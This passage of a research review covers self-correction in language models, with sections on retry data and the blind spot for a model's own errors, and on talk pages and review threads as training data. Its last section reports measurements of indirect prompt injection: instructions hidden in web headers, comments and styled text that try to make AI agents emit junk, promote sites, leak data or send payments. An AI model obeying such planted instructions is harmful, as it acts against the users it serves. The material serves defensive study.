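The gain may not come entirely from going back. On the hardest medium problems, a retry rate of 0.2 raised accuracy by 14 points. Rescuing 14 problems in 100 takes at least 14 retries, so fewer than 30 retries could be enough to produce that gain. But retry data might also improve the model's first attempts, because it shows which steps are impossible at each point and error-free solutions don't.

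### Why detection wasn't enough

Error detection was much easier to obtain. Ye and colleagues added a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to the model trained on error-free solutions. The probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, but it recognised only about 60% of the steps where the model had gone wrong.

The researchers then had a program delete a line whenever the probe signalled a mistake and let the model try again. In one case, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, evidently because the model's second attempt was often no better than its first. Keeping up to 32 candidate solutions in parallel and choosing the most probable one hardly helped either. Pretraining on retry data raised accuracy in the same case to about 95%.

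Adding the skill after pretraining was also difficult. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The researchers applied it to the error-free model using data with a retry rate of 0.2. The average score was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the number of added parameters and on masking, compared with 91.8% before the fine-tuning and 96.2% for a model pretrained on the same kind of data. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised the score to 96.9%, but it took as many additional tokens as the original pretraining. The researchers therefore recommend including retry data in pretraining.

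They also tried a simpler substitute that needs no knowledge of the dependencies. It takes the start of a later line from the correct solution and inserts it earlier in the solution as a fake mistake. Some of these "mistakes" are valid steps, because a problem can often be solved in more than one order. At a retry rate of 0.1, the average score was 95.5%, slightly better than with genuine mistakes at that rate. At 0.5, it fell to 74.6%, far below error-free training. Real edit histories also contain many changes that replace one acceptable wording with another, so this result is a reason not to treat every edit as a correction.

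The comparison is cleaner than any of the experiments on edits in the previous section, but the task is very narrow. It has one main kind of mistake, an unambiguous right answer and a marker immediately after the mistake. The mistake is only a name, so the model never has to undo a calculation or a paragraph of argument built on it. The models trained on error-free data had also never seen a correction, whereas a model trained on the web has seen at least some. Ye and colleagues expect the principle, but not the data, to carry over to larger models.

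### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried a similar method on existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They masked the wrong steps. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on correct solutions only.

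The planted errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. In Sudoku, two of the three models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

The researchers then cut solutions off right after an error and let the models continue. The models recognised planted errors well, but were much worse at recognising errors that the copy trained on correct solutions had made naturally. Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell from 94% to 8% in Sudoku, and gemma-3's fell from 83% to 20% in multiplication. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 still recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original one.

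The planted errors were realistic in themselves. When Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 of them for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared in the sample. Planted and natural errors probably differ in where they occur. A model goes wrong where it gives the wrong step a high probability, and for the same reason it tends to continue as if the step were right. A program mostly plants errors where the model would have had no trouble, which makes them easier to notice.

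Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, which Ye and colleagues had advised against, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier experiment. It also shows that a model can learn to fix the errors in its training data almost perfectly and still miss the errors it makes itself.

Three other studies separate the habit of correcting from success at it:

- *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) interferes with a model's internal states to push its answers off topic. After LoRA fine-tuning on self-corrections, Llama-3.1-8B tried again more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. The interference continued throughout, which may have limited what any correction could achieve.
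- *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on worked solutions with different shares of reflections that turn a wrong answer into a right one. The models' overall accuracy differed by at most 1.7%, and they became no more likely to fix a wrong answer. More reflection in the training data mainly improved the first answer.
- *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a pilot in which models trained on corrections that a checker had verified. The more of this training they had, the better they predicted new corrections. But when they had to continue from an error themselves, they solved fewer problems than a model with the standard training.

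The pilot is the most relevant to edit histories, because pretraining on a diff also trains a model to predict a correction someone else wrote. A lower loss on corrections evidently doesn't guarantee the model will make them.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025) tries to distinguish these cases in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing an identical error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. The model objects that the answer is 2 when the user's message contains the answer 3, but when its own reply already begins "The answer is 3", it ends the reply without correcting the error.

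The measure is the share of the model's correcting ability that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in its own reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in reasoning to see how much less often they reach the right answer when an error is their own than when the user makes it. Tsui calls this relative drop the blind spot, so a model that reaches the right answer in 60% of cases with the user's errors and 15% with its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors and 448 problems with genuine errors from other models.

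Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These models could therefore already fix most of the errors they had left uncorrected. In short answers, part of the effect may be that a model can't stop after "Wait".

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely contain a mistake and its correction. To check, Tsui counted correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in eight datasets, including these:

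| Post-training dataset | Markers in the median example | Markers at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 (reasoning) | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts (reasoning) | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 (reasoning) | 170 | 278 |

The counts are crude because "But" and "No" often have nothing to do with correction, and reasoning examples contain more of every word because they are much longer. Tsui provided better evidence by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not mathematical, yet the model improved in mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit.

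LoRA failed in the grade-school experiment but worked here, probably because the iGSM model had never been trained on corrections, while Llama could already correct itself and only had to do so more often. This also fits the finding that fine-tuning the same Llama model raised the number of correction attempts but not their success rate, since more attempts at the same success rate still fix more errors.

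The result also weakens the conjecture about deleted mistakes. If one word can prompt models to make most of the missing corrections, they must have learned a good deal about correcting errors from pretraining on mostly finished documents, even though they tend not to start correcting on their own.

Most of the errors behind the 64.5% figure were planted, so it doesn't estimate how often models miss errors in normal use. For errors that models had made themselves, Tsui could measure only the share they caught when the same text appeared in a user's message, which was 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest anywhere, which would agree with what Wu and colleagues found.

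### Missing examples or growing errors?

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, look for the cause inside the network. In their account, an error disturbs the model's internal state, and each step of writing passes the disturbance on. They multiply together the matrices $J_t$ that describe how a small change at one step affects the next:

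$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It indicates whether a disturbance grows or dies out when the operation is repeated. The paper claims that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1. It reports a $\rho$ of 1.31 and 1.22 for two models tuned on example answers, which had blind spots over 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, which had blind spots below 10%.

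The pattern is neat, but the theory doesn't explain the effect of "Wait". It says a marker works if its relative influence on the internal state, $\kappa$, exceeds a threshold:

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The paper concedes that this threshold is meaningless when $\rho$ is 1 or more, which it describes as the only case with a blind spot. It shows "Wait" working at a $\rho$ of 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to correct. The proof also derives that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

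The reported results are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu's main table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four models without any intervention, but the four rates they report elsewhere average about 36%. The 64.5% figure is identical to Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models.

A more basic objection is that Tsui's two conditions contain the same error in the same words and differ only in who the error is attributed to. A theory about how errors grow therefore has to explain why attribution would affect growth. Tsui asserts that an error in the user's message enters the network differently, but in the benchmark both errors enter as ordinary tokens that the model didn't generate.

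Tsui tested the mechanism more directly by comparing two models' internal states for "user's error" and "own error". The difference between these states pointed in a similar direction across all three sets of problems. Shifting the state towards "user's error" made the models correct more of their own errors, while shifts in random directions generally did little. "Wait" hardly moved the state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

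The data-based explanation is therefore much better supported, although it doesn't cover what happens inside the network. The two accounts are largely compatible. Petrova and Vejsiu also claim that tuning on error-free examples raises $\rho$ and that reinforcement learning lowers it, so the blind spot begins with training in their theory too.

### What pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute

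Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. When they became common in early 2025, many researchers thought the models learned to check and revise their reasoning through reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, looked for this behavior during pretraining, using 40 versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points. The researchers gave each version faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," on six sets of tasks, which made 240 combinations of version and task set.

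OLMo-2 recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations when another model had produced the faulty reasoning, and in 154 when the reasoning was its own. A single recovery is a low bar, but accuracy on others' errors also rose clearly with the amount of pretraining (an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of the computing power used). With more pretraining, the models pointed out their own mistakes more often too, but on most tasks their accuracy improved much less. The test for own errors was also harder, because it included only questions that every version of a given size had answered wrongly.

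Models therefore gain some ability to correct errors from pretraining, and they learn to detect errors before they learn to correct their own. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) likewise found that a pretrained Qwen2.5 model sometimes reflects spontaneously, though far less often than a version tuned on a reasoning model's output. Essential AI's researchers were surprised that ordinary web text could teach this and left open which documents are responsible. Edit histories and discussions could be, but so could worked solutions and forum threads.

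Reinforcement learning then seems to build on a model's existing ability to correct itself. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection, correction and backtracking became more frequent during training. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of the same behaviour from a Llama model that had no extra fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning. But *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that such behaviour sometimes exists before reinforcement learning, which doesn't always increase it. According to *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), models that already tend to verify and backtrack gain more from reinforcement learning, and a little fine-tuning can give other models the same advantage.

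Reinforcement learning avoids the main weakness of planted errors because the model practises on its own errors. When the reward depends on the final answer, the model gets no extra reward for writing "Wait" unless its answer improves. This training doesn't require a collected correction for each mistake, but a program must be able to check the answers.

Tsui found that reasoning models have a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning that they fix their own errors more readily than a user's. Across the three sets of problems, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch off, scored 89.4% with the mode on and 4.5% with it off, so the same parameters can produce either behaviour.

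### How a diff differs from retry data

No published experiment seems to have trained matching models on retry data, diffs and revision histories and then compared how well they correct themselves. Any comparison of the formats is therefore an inference from their layout and from the experiments above.

For the bridge, retry data would read "It opened in 1931. GO BACK. It opened in 1932." A diff has the same two sentences in the same order, but its minus sign comes before the error, while the "GO BACK" marker comes after it. To predict "GO BACK", a model has to detect that what it has just written is wrong. In a diff, the minus sign marks the old line as wrong before the line begins. If the original article comes before the diff, the model does have to find the error to predict the minus sign, but this trains it to repair finished text rather than to correct itself while writing.

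| Feature of retry data | Old versions as separate documents | Diff | Pull request with review and second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error and correction share a context | No | Yes | Yes |
| The correction comes right after the error | No | Usually | No, the rest of the attempt and the review come between |
| The sign that something is wrong comes after the error | There is no sign | No, it comes before | Yes, in the review |
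| The writer stops at the error, with the rest unwritten | No | No | No |
| The replacement is known to be right | No | No | No, but a reviewer has accepted it |

A pull request comes closest to showing self-correction, because the reviewer's objection follows the faulty attempt, as in the page-count example. But the objection comes from another person after the attempt is complete, so a model may learn to respond to criticism instead of interrupting itself.

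All three kinds of record also contain few of the mistakes most relevant to the conjecture, which are the ones writers catch while writing. A wiki or code archive stores a version only when someone saves it. If an editor types 1931 and changes it to 1932 before saving, the archive has no record of the mistake. Revision histories therefore contain mainly the errors that their authors overlooked before saving.

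In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models on both kinds of material. The models write by inserting and deleting tokens at a cursor. To teach self-correction, Diab created synthetic typing sequences in which about one token in 20 was wrong and the next action deleted it. The trained models deleted accidental repetitions with a probability of about 0.86 and correct tokens with a probability of at most 0.04, but they rarely caught a plausible wrong word.

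To train an editing model, Diab converted pairs of drafts and revisions into deletions and insertions, working through each diff from the end of the text to the beginning. The model scored up to 7.2 SARI points higher than a similar model that rewrote the whole text, but it was worse at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. Diab didn't test whether the editing data also made a model better at catching its own errors as it wrote.

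A builder could make a diff more like retry data by placing the faulty line after the text that precedes it, followed by a marker and the replacement. The marker would then be in the right place, but the errors would still be other people's rather than the model's own, and many of the replacements would reflect taste. The failures with planted errors and fake mistakes suggest that both problems could be serious.

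## Do talk pages and review threads teach disagreement?

Nobody seems to have tested whether pretraining on editors' arguments makes a general model better at handling disagreement. Some corpora include these arguments, which contain objections and reasons that the finished article or program leaves out. Most existing experiments either train models to predict how a discussion will end or test how well general models apply Wikipedia's rules, and their results are modest.

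### Which corpora include the arguments

The Common Pile is one of the few known corpora that include Wikipedia's talk pages. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) kept only the latest version of each page. A talk page loses less this way than an article does, because editors normally add replies below earlier ones, so the latest version still shows the discussion.

The researchers give one total for all Wikimedia text, 57.4 GB after filtering, so the share of talk pages is unknown. It may be small, since *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) cites a 2012 study in which 27% of Wikipedia articles had a talk page. Much of the discussion may also contain little disagreement. On Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts, disagreement made up only 6 to 7% of the labels researchers gave to a sample of discussions, though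 Wikipedia's editors may well argue more.

Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) uses rendered pages, so it could preserve the banners warning readers that editors disagree about an article's neutrality or accuracy. But *WikiContradict* (2024) reports that dataset builders typically remove such tags from Wikipedia text. A model then trains on the contested passage without the warning.

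Discussions from code projects are easier to find in training data. The Common Pile's builders assembled about 177 million GitHub threads before checking licences, and StarCoder 2's dataset has 11 billion tokens of issue threads. Lozhkov and colleagues, who built the StarCoder 2 dataset, used the number of participants as a sign of quality. They kept threads with at least two people, plus one-person threads that had short comments and at most ten events. This removed 38% of the issues that had passed the earlier filters. Pull requests had to be approved or merged, but issues didn't have to be resolved, so the issue threads can include proposals that were never adopted.

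The researchers also replaced participants' names with numbers that restart in each thread. The numbers show whether the person who accepts a fix also reported the problem. The text doesn't always show whom a remark addresses, because the researchers removed mentions of participants' names from the messages. In pull requests, identifiers also help by linking a review comment to the one it answers.

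### A dispute over one sentence

A typical dispute has a claim, an objection, an appeal to a source or rule, and then a settlement or a stalemate. *I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reproduces parts of an October 2010 dispute about Wikipedia's article "Climate change denial".

The dispute began when one editor wrote on the talk page that the title wasn't neutral and, four minutes later, renamed the article "Criticism of Climate Change". In the edit summary, the editor wrote that only the deniers' opponents call it denial. Another editor objected that evening that the neutrality rule doesn't mean balancing two sides, and that Wikipedia doesn't present fringe claims as more credible than they are. A week later the article's first sentence began with the old name again.

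By then a third editor, DGaw, had complained that the whole article took a position against the people it described. DGaw added a hedge to the first sentence, and about four hours later an editor called Dmcq took it out:

```
- a term used to describe those said to be downplaying
+ a term used to describe attempts to downplay
```

Dmcq argued in an edit summary that the second sentence was already hedged and that "two lots of infuding" were unnecessary. On the talk page, DGaw asked what "infuding" was and said that, without the hedge, the sentence stated the deniers' motives as fact instead of attributing that view to the people who use the term. Dmcq couldn't remember what word "infuding" was meant to be, but replied that "has been associated with" in the second sentence already made the attribution without blurring the subject. The published excerpt ends with neither editor persuaded.

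The article kept only the phrase "attempts to downplay". A model trained on the article would learn that wording with no indication that anyone had objected to it. A diff would add the deleted hedge and perhaps Dmcq's summary, but not DGaw's reason for the hedge. The talk page has both sides' reasons but not the edit summary, so DGaw's question about "infuding" makes no sense there. De Kock and Vlachos therefore inserted the edit summaries into the conversations by date. The Common Pile's builders describe no such step and treat each page as a separate document.

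### Predicting how an argument will end

De Kock and Vlachos used 7,425 Wikipedia talk-page disputes to train models for a single task, predicting whether the participants would ask a volunteer to mediate. They found the disputes by searching Wikipedia's edit history for edits that added a dispute banner, then matched each banner to the nearest talk-page conversation involving the same editor. In a check of 100 matches, 88 were real disagreements.

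Only about 200 disputes had gone to mediation. The researchers compared each with up to ten others of the same length, so that a model couldn't succeed just by counting posts. They scored models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.1 for random guessing on this data and 1 for perfect prediction. The best model scored 0.29 on complete discussions and 0.19 on the first halves. Even the lower score beat models that used only the toxicity or sentiment of the whole discussion, so how people argued was more informative than how rude they were. Adding edit summaries also improved the predictions.

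Mediation is only a rough sign of failure, because editors may give up on a dispute without asking for help. When the researchers judged 35 disputes themselves, they agreed with the label in 25.

A larger line of work predicts whether a civil conversation will end in a personal attack. Its Wikipedia dataset has 4,188 conversations between editors, about half of which end in an attack. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) compares an open Mistral model trained for this task with the general model GPT-4o, which received only a few examples in its prompt. The Mistral model, which also generated possible continuations of each conversation before predicting, was more accurate. GPT-4o predicted an attack in 73.6% of cases. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) studies a similar problem on GitHub, using a general model that first summarises how a thread is developing and then predicts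 whether it will turn hostile.

Many of these predictors raise too many alarms. After each new comment $u_k$, they estimate the probability of an eventual attack and raise an alarm if it exceeds a fixed threshold $T$:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid u_1, \dots, u_k) > T$$

In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025), Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues trained 13 models on debates from Reddit's Change My View forum to predict whether a conversation would turn uncivil. The most accurate, Gemma2 9B, was right in 71.0% of cases but wrongly predicted incivility in 34.2% of the conversations that stayed civil. It was also the most accurate on the Wikipedia data.

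People and models differ in how they predict attacks in online debates. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers read Reddit debates one comment at a time and predict whether an attack would follow. In their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2. They missed more attacks than the model but raised false alarms in only 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with its 36.2%. They were better at recognising tense moments that were about to pass. By the model's own estimate, tension fell right after 61% of its alarms but only 24% of theirs.

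Knowing when an argument can still recover is one of the more useful things talk pages might teach. The Wikipedia dataset is a poor source for it because its creators excluded conversations with rude comments before the last comment, which removed most of the arguments that recovered.

All these models output a probability or a yes-or-no answer. As with recorded corrections, predicting what people did doesn't show that a model would itself state an objection fairly or concede a point.

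### General models and Wikipedia's rules

*Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium could tell if edits broke Wikipedia's neutrality rule. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models rewrote biased passages, they usually removed the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many other changes. Paid raters preferred the models' versions.

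These models are now old, and the test may be partly at fault. It counts the editors' decision as correct, although in some cases the researchers thought the model had followed the rule more faithfully. Together, the results suggest that the models could write in a neutral tone without knowing what Wikipedia's editors consider neutral. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors still complained that model-written text was too positive or promotional to be neutral. Talk pages record many arguments about what counts as neutral, so training on them might help, but neither study varied the training data.

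Other work looks for disagreements between articles that nobody may have discussed yet. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same time when they used the paper's tool, which searches for conflicting passages with a language model. *WikiContradict* turns contradictions that editors had already marked into 253 test cases for models. General models can help find disagreements when a program gives them the conflicting passages, which is a different skill from having learned during pretraining that a fact is contested.

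### What code reviewers' comments teach

Researchers have trained models on code review for years, usually by pairing a diff with the comment that a reviewer wrote about it. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, examined 383 random pairs from a widely used dataset of 117,739. Two reviewers judged whether a model that had only the diff could be expected to write the comment, and whether the comment called for some action. They rejected 184 pairs, or 48%:

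| Problem | Pairs | Most common case |
|---|---|---|
| The comment requests no change | 98 | A question to the programmer (56) |
| The comment depends on something outside the diff | 61 | Background that the diff doesn't reveal (44) |
| The meaning is unclear | 25 | An incomplete or vague remark (20) |

Automatic cleaning didn't solve the problem. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini sort the pairs, and describing these categories in the prompt made little difference.

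Although the rejected comments are poor examples for a tool that should request specific changes, some of them may be the best examples for learning about disagreement. Objections often start with a question like "Why did you do it this way?", and a reviewer who admits to being unsure expresses doubt that doesn't appear in the finished code. Centellas-Claros and colleagues call such comments a legitimate part of review and argue against treating them just as noise. Including the whole thread would also supply some of the missing background.

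Some developers are replacing human review comments with generated ones. *Sphinx* (2026) has a language model attempt a pull request, compares the attempt with the merged code, and generates review comments from the differences. These comments refer to real differences in the code, but no one raised the objections or answered them.

Leaving out review comments may lose less than it seems to. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the original request, first version and merged version for each of 100 pull requests, but not the reviewers' comments. They asked it to infer what a reviewer might have said about the first version. On average over three runs, it recovered 81% of the 126 concerns that human reviewers had raised. When an objection leads to an edit, a strong model can evidently infer most of the objection from the edit.

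The sample favours that result, though. Each pull request had exactly two commits and a single purpose, and the researchers used the later code changes to match comments to versions. When a programmer successfully rebuts an objection, there is no edit from which to infer it. Likewise, the final wording of the climate article gives no hint of DGaw's complaint. The discussion is therefore most valuable as training data where the objection failed.

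### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have pretrained matching models with and without talk pages. Kandpal and colleagues came fairly close when they trained separate 1.7-billion-parameter models on individual sources, for 28 billion tokens each, to decide how heavily to weight each source. But they treated all Wikimedia text as one source, and they tested general knowledge and common sense, not disagreement.

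A better experiment would train at least four copies of a model on the same number of tokens:

- Articles only, with other ordinary text making up the total.
- Articles and talk pages as separate documents.
- Articles joined to their talk pages and edit summaries.
- Articles and an equal amount of conversation from elsewhere, such as technical forums.

The last copy is needed because any benefit might come from dialogue in general. The third would show whether the argument has to appear in the same context as the text it discusses. Each recipe would need several runs and the same later tuning.

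The test disputes and their articles would have to be absent from all the training data. Researchers could give small models an article and a proposed change, then check whether the models assign a higher probability to the real objection than to one from another dispute. Larger models could write the objection, name the relevant rule, or say what evidence would settle the matter. For the Ostrell Bridge, a good answer would give 1932 as the opening year and explain that the plaque shows 1931 because it commemorates the ceremony. The researchers should also check whether the models trained on talk pages had become ruder or more likely to call settled facts disputed.

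### Should builders include them?

The argument for including talk pages in training data is that they show why editors trusted one source over another and how sure they were, while articles state conclusions in a uniformly confident tone. This benefit is plausible but unmeasured, and the drawbacks are easier to identify.

One problem is hostility. The Common Pile applied a toxicity filter to GitHub threads and chat logs but not to Wikimedia text. De Kock and Vlachos cite low estimates of antisocial behaviour on Wikipedia, but they dropped conversations of more than 50 posts because these were often flame wars. Filtering can also remove useful examples, as the Wikipedia dataset without recoveries shows. A filter that judges whole threads would probably discard a heated argument that ended in a sensible compromise.

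Personal data is another problem. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but they don't describe replacing usernames, some of which are real names. Wikipedia has long identified unregistered editors by their IP addresses, so two of them in an argument could get the same placeholder. Numbering the speakers, as in StarCoder 2's threads, hides their names but still shows which comments came from the same person.

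The last concern is that a few persistent people may dominate. In De Kock and Vlachos's comparison, the median dispute had two participants, or three if it went to mediation. With so few people, the outcome may depend as much on who had more time as on who had the better argument, and a model has no direct way to distinguish the two. None of these studies measures how much of the talk-page text the most active editors write. Numbering the speakers afresh in each thread would make their dominance harder to detect, because one person who argued the same point in a hundred threads would look like a hundred people.

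## Do models obey hidden instructions in pages they read?

Models usually don't obey hidden instructions, at least not the crude ones now found on the web. In the largest test of real examples, models followed the instruction in about 1.6% of runs. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often. Instructions that researchers wrote have worked much more often. These results are for trained models that read a page while answering a user, which doesn't change their parameters.

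### One stream of tokens

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the Ostrell Bridge opened, and the assistant looks up the article. The model receives a single sequence of tokens with the developer's instructions $d$, the user's question $q$ and the web page $w$. It predicts each token of its answer, $a_t$, from all of these and from the answer so far:

$$p_\theta(a_t \mid d, q, w, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

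This formula gives the user's question no more authority than the page, so a sentence on the page that looks like a request can shift the probabilities just as the question does.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no separate channel for data, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

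Developers imitate such a channel with role markers, special tokens that show where the user's message or a web page begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model is meant to respond to text marked as the user's, and to use text marked as a tool's output, such as a web page, without obeying it. But models learn these rules only from examples in post-training, and nothing forces them to comply.

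### Who hides instructions, and where

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as en.wikipedia.org). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, both in the pages and in the headers, the technical fields that a server sends with a page. They found 27,860 matches and, after review, confirmed 12,075 of them as instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000.

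The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no other site links to, bringing the total to 15,387. They searched these services specifically for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common such instructions are.

| Where the instruction was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
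| Response headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data for search engines and other programs | 1,996 | 13% |
| HTML comments | 356 | 2.3% |
| Comments in JavaScript or XML | 319 | 2.1% |
| Page metadata and titles | 221 | 1.4% |

So about 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display as part of the page. Most of these would never reach an assistant that reads extracted text.

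In January 2026, the researchers used a browser to open the pages that had instructions in ordinary elements. Styling hid 2,703 of these instructions, 236 were visible, and most of the others had disappeared. Altogether, the researchers count about 87% of the instructions as hidden, which may be slightly too high. They treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible web design, but many people can read text slightly below that.

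Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample themselves, so most weren't the result of outsiders tampering with a site. Another 17.6% were in material that others supplied, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other posts by visitors.

Many of the instructions were copied. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Four of the ten most common templates each came from a single host, so a few large sites strongly influence these counts.

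The researchers allowed an instruction to have more than one purpose:

- Disruption (8,894 cases), nearly always by asking for meaningless output.
- Data protection (4,093), such as objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text.
- Identifying bots (3,096), for example by asking an AI that fills in a job application to include a telltale phrase.
- Promotion (1,521), including requests for good reviews, citations or a high rating for a job candidate.
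- Data theft (13).
- Unclear (2,632).

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but many site owners who ask for random numbers probably just want to spoil the data of companies that scrape their pages. Much of the material looks more like a protest against scraping than an attack on users.

Many of these instructions stay online for a long time. The researchers looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 93.1% for copies from three months earlier. These figures leave out instructions that site owners had removed before October 2025, so they overstate how long a typical instruction lasts. By January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone.

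### Google's scan

*AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, 2026) describes Google's scan of several versions of Common Crawl's archive. The main difficulty was false positives, because most pages that contained typical injection phrases were research papers, blog posts or security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore searched for the phrases first, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and finally had people check the results. Of the matches Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, 57% were also false positives.

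Google sorted the genuine cases into harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion in search results, data theft, destruction and attempts to deter AI agents. Data theft and destruction make up its malicious category, which grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be from a very small base. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

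Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares these results with a report from the same week by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found instructions intended to make AI agents send money, and thought the templates shared between sites suggested organised tools. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that by July another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text designed to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

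Scans of an archive can also miss many hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording and in most other languages. A site can send different text to AI agents than to other visitors, and Common Crawl has only what its own crawler received. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) looks for this by comparing what a site returns to an AI agent with what it returns to an ordinary Chrome browser.

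HTML comments matter much more on GitHub than on the open web. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and reader comments there. About 4.9 million of them, or 3.4%, contained hidden text, nearly all of it in HTML comments. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but a coding agent that reads the raw text receives them. The count includes all hidden text, much of which is probably harmless, such as leftover advice from bug report templates.

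### How often models comply

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They picked 100 different instructions at random, each on a real page, and prepared four versions of every page. They asked 13 models to summarise each version, and they read all 5,200 answers.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
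| Snapshot, a structured description of the page after a browser has rendered it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
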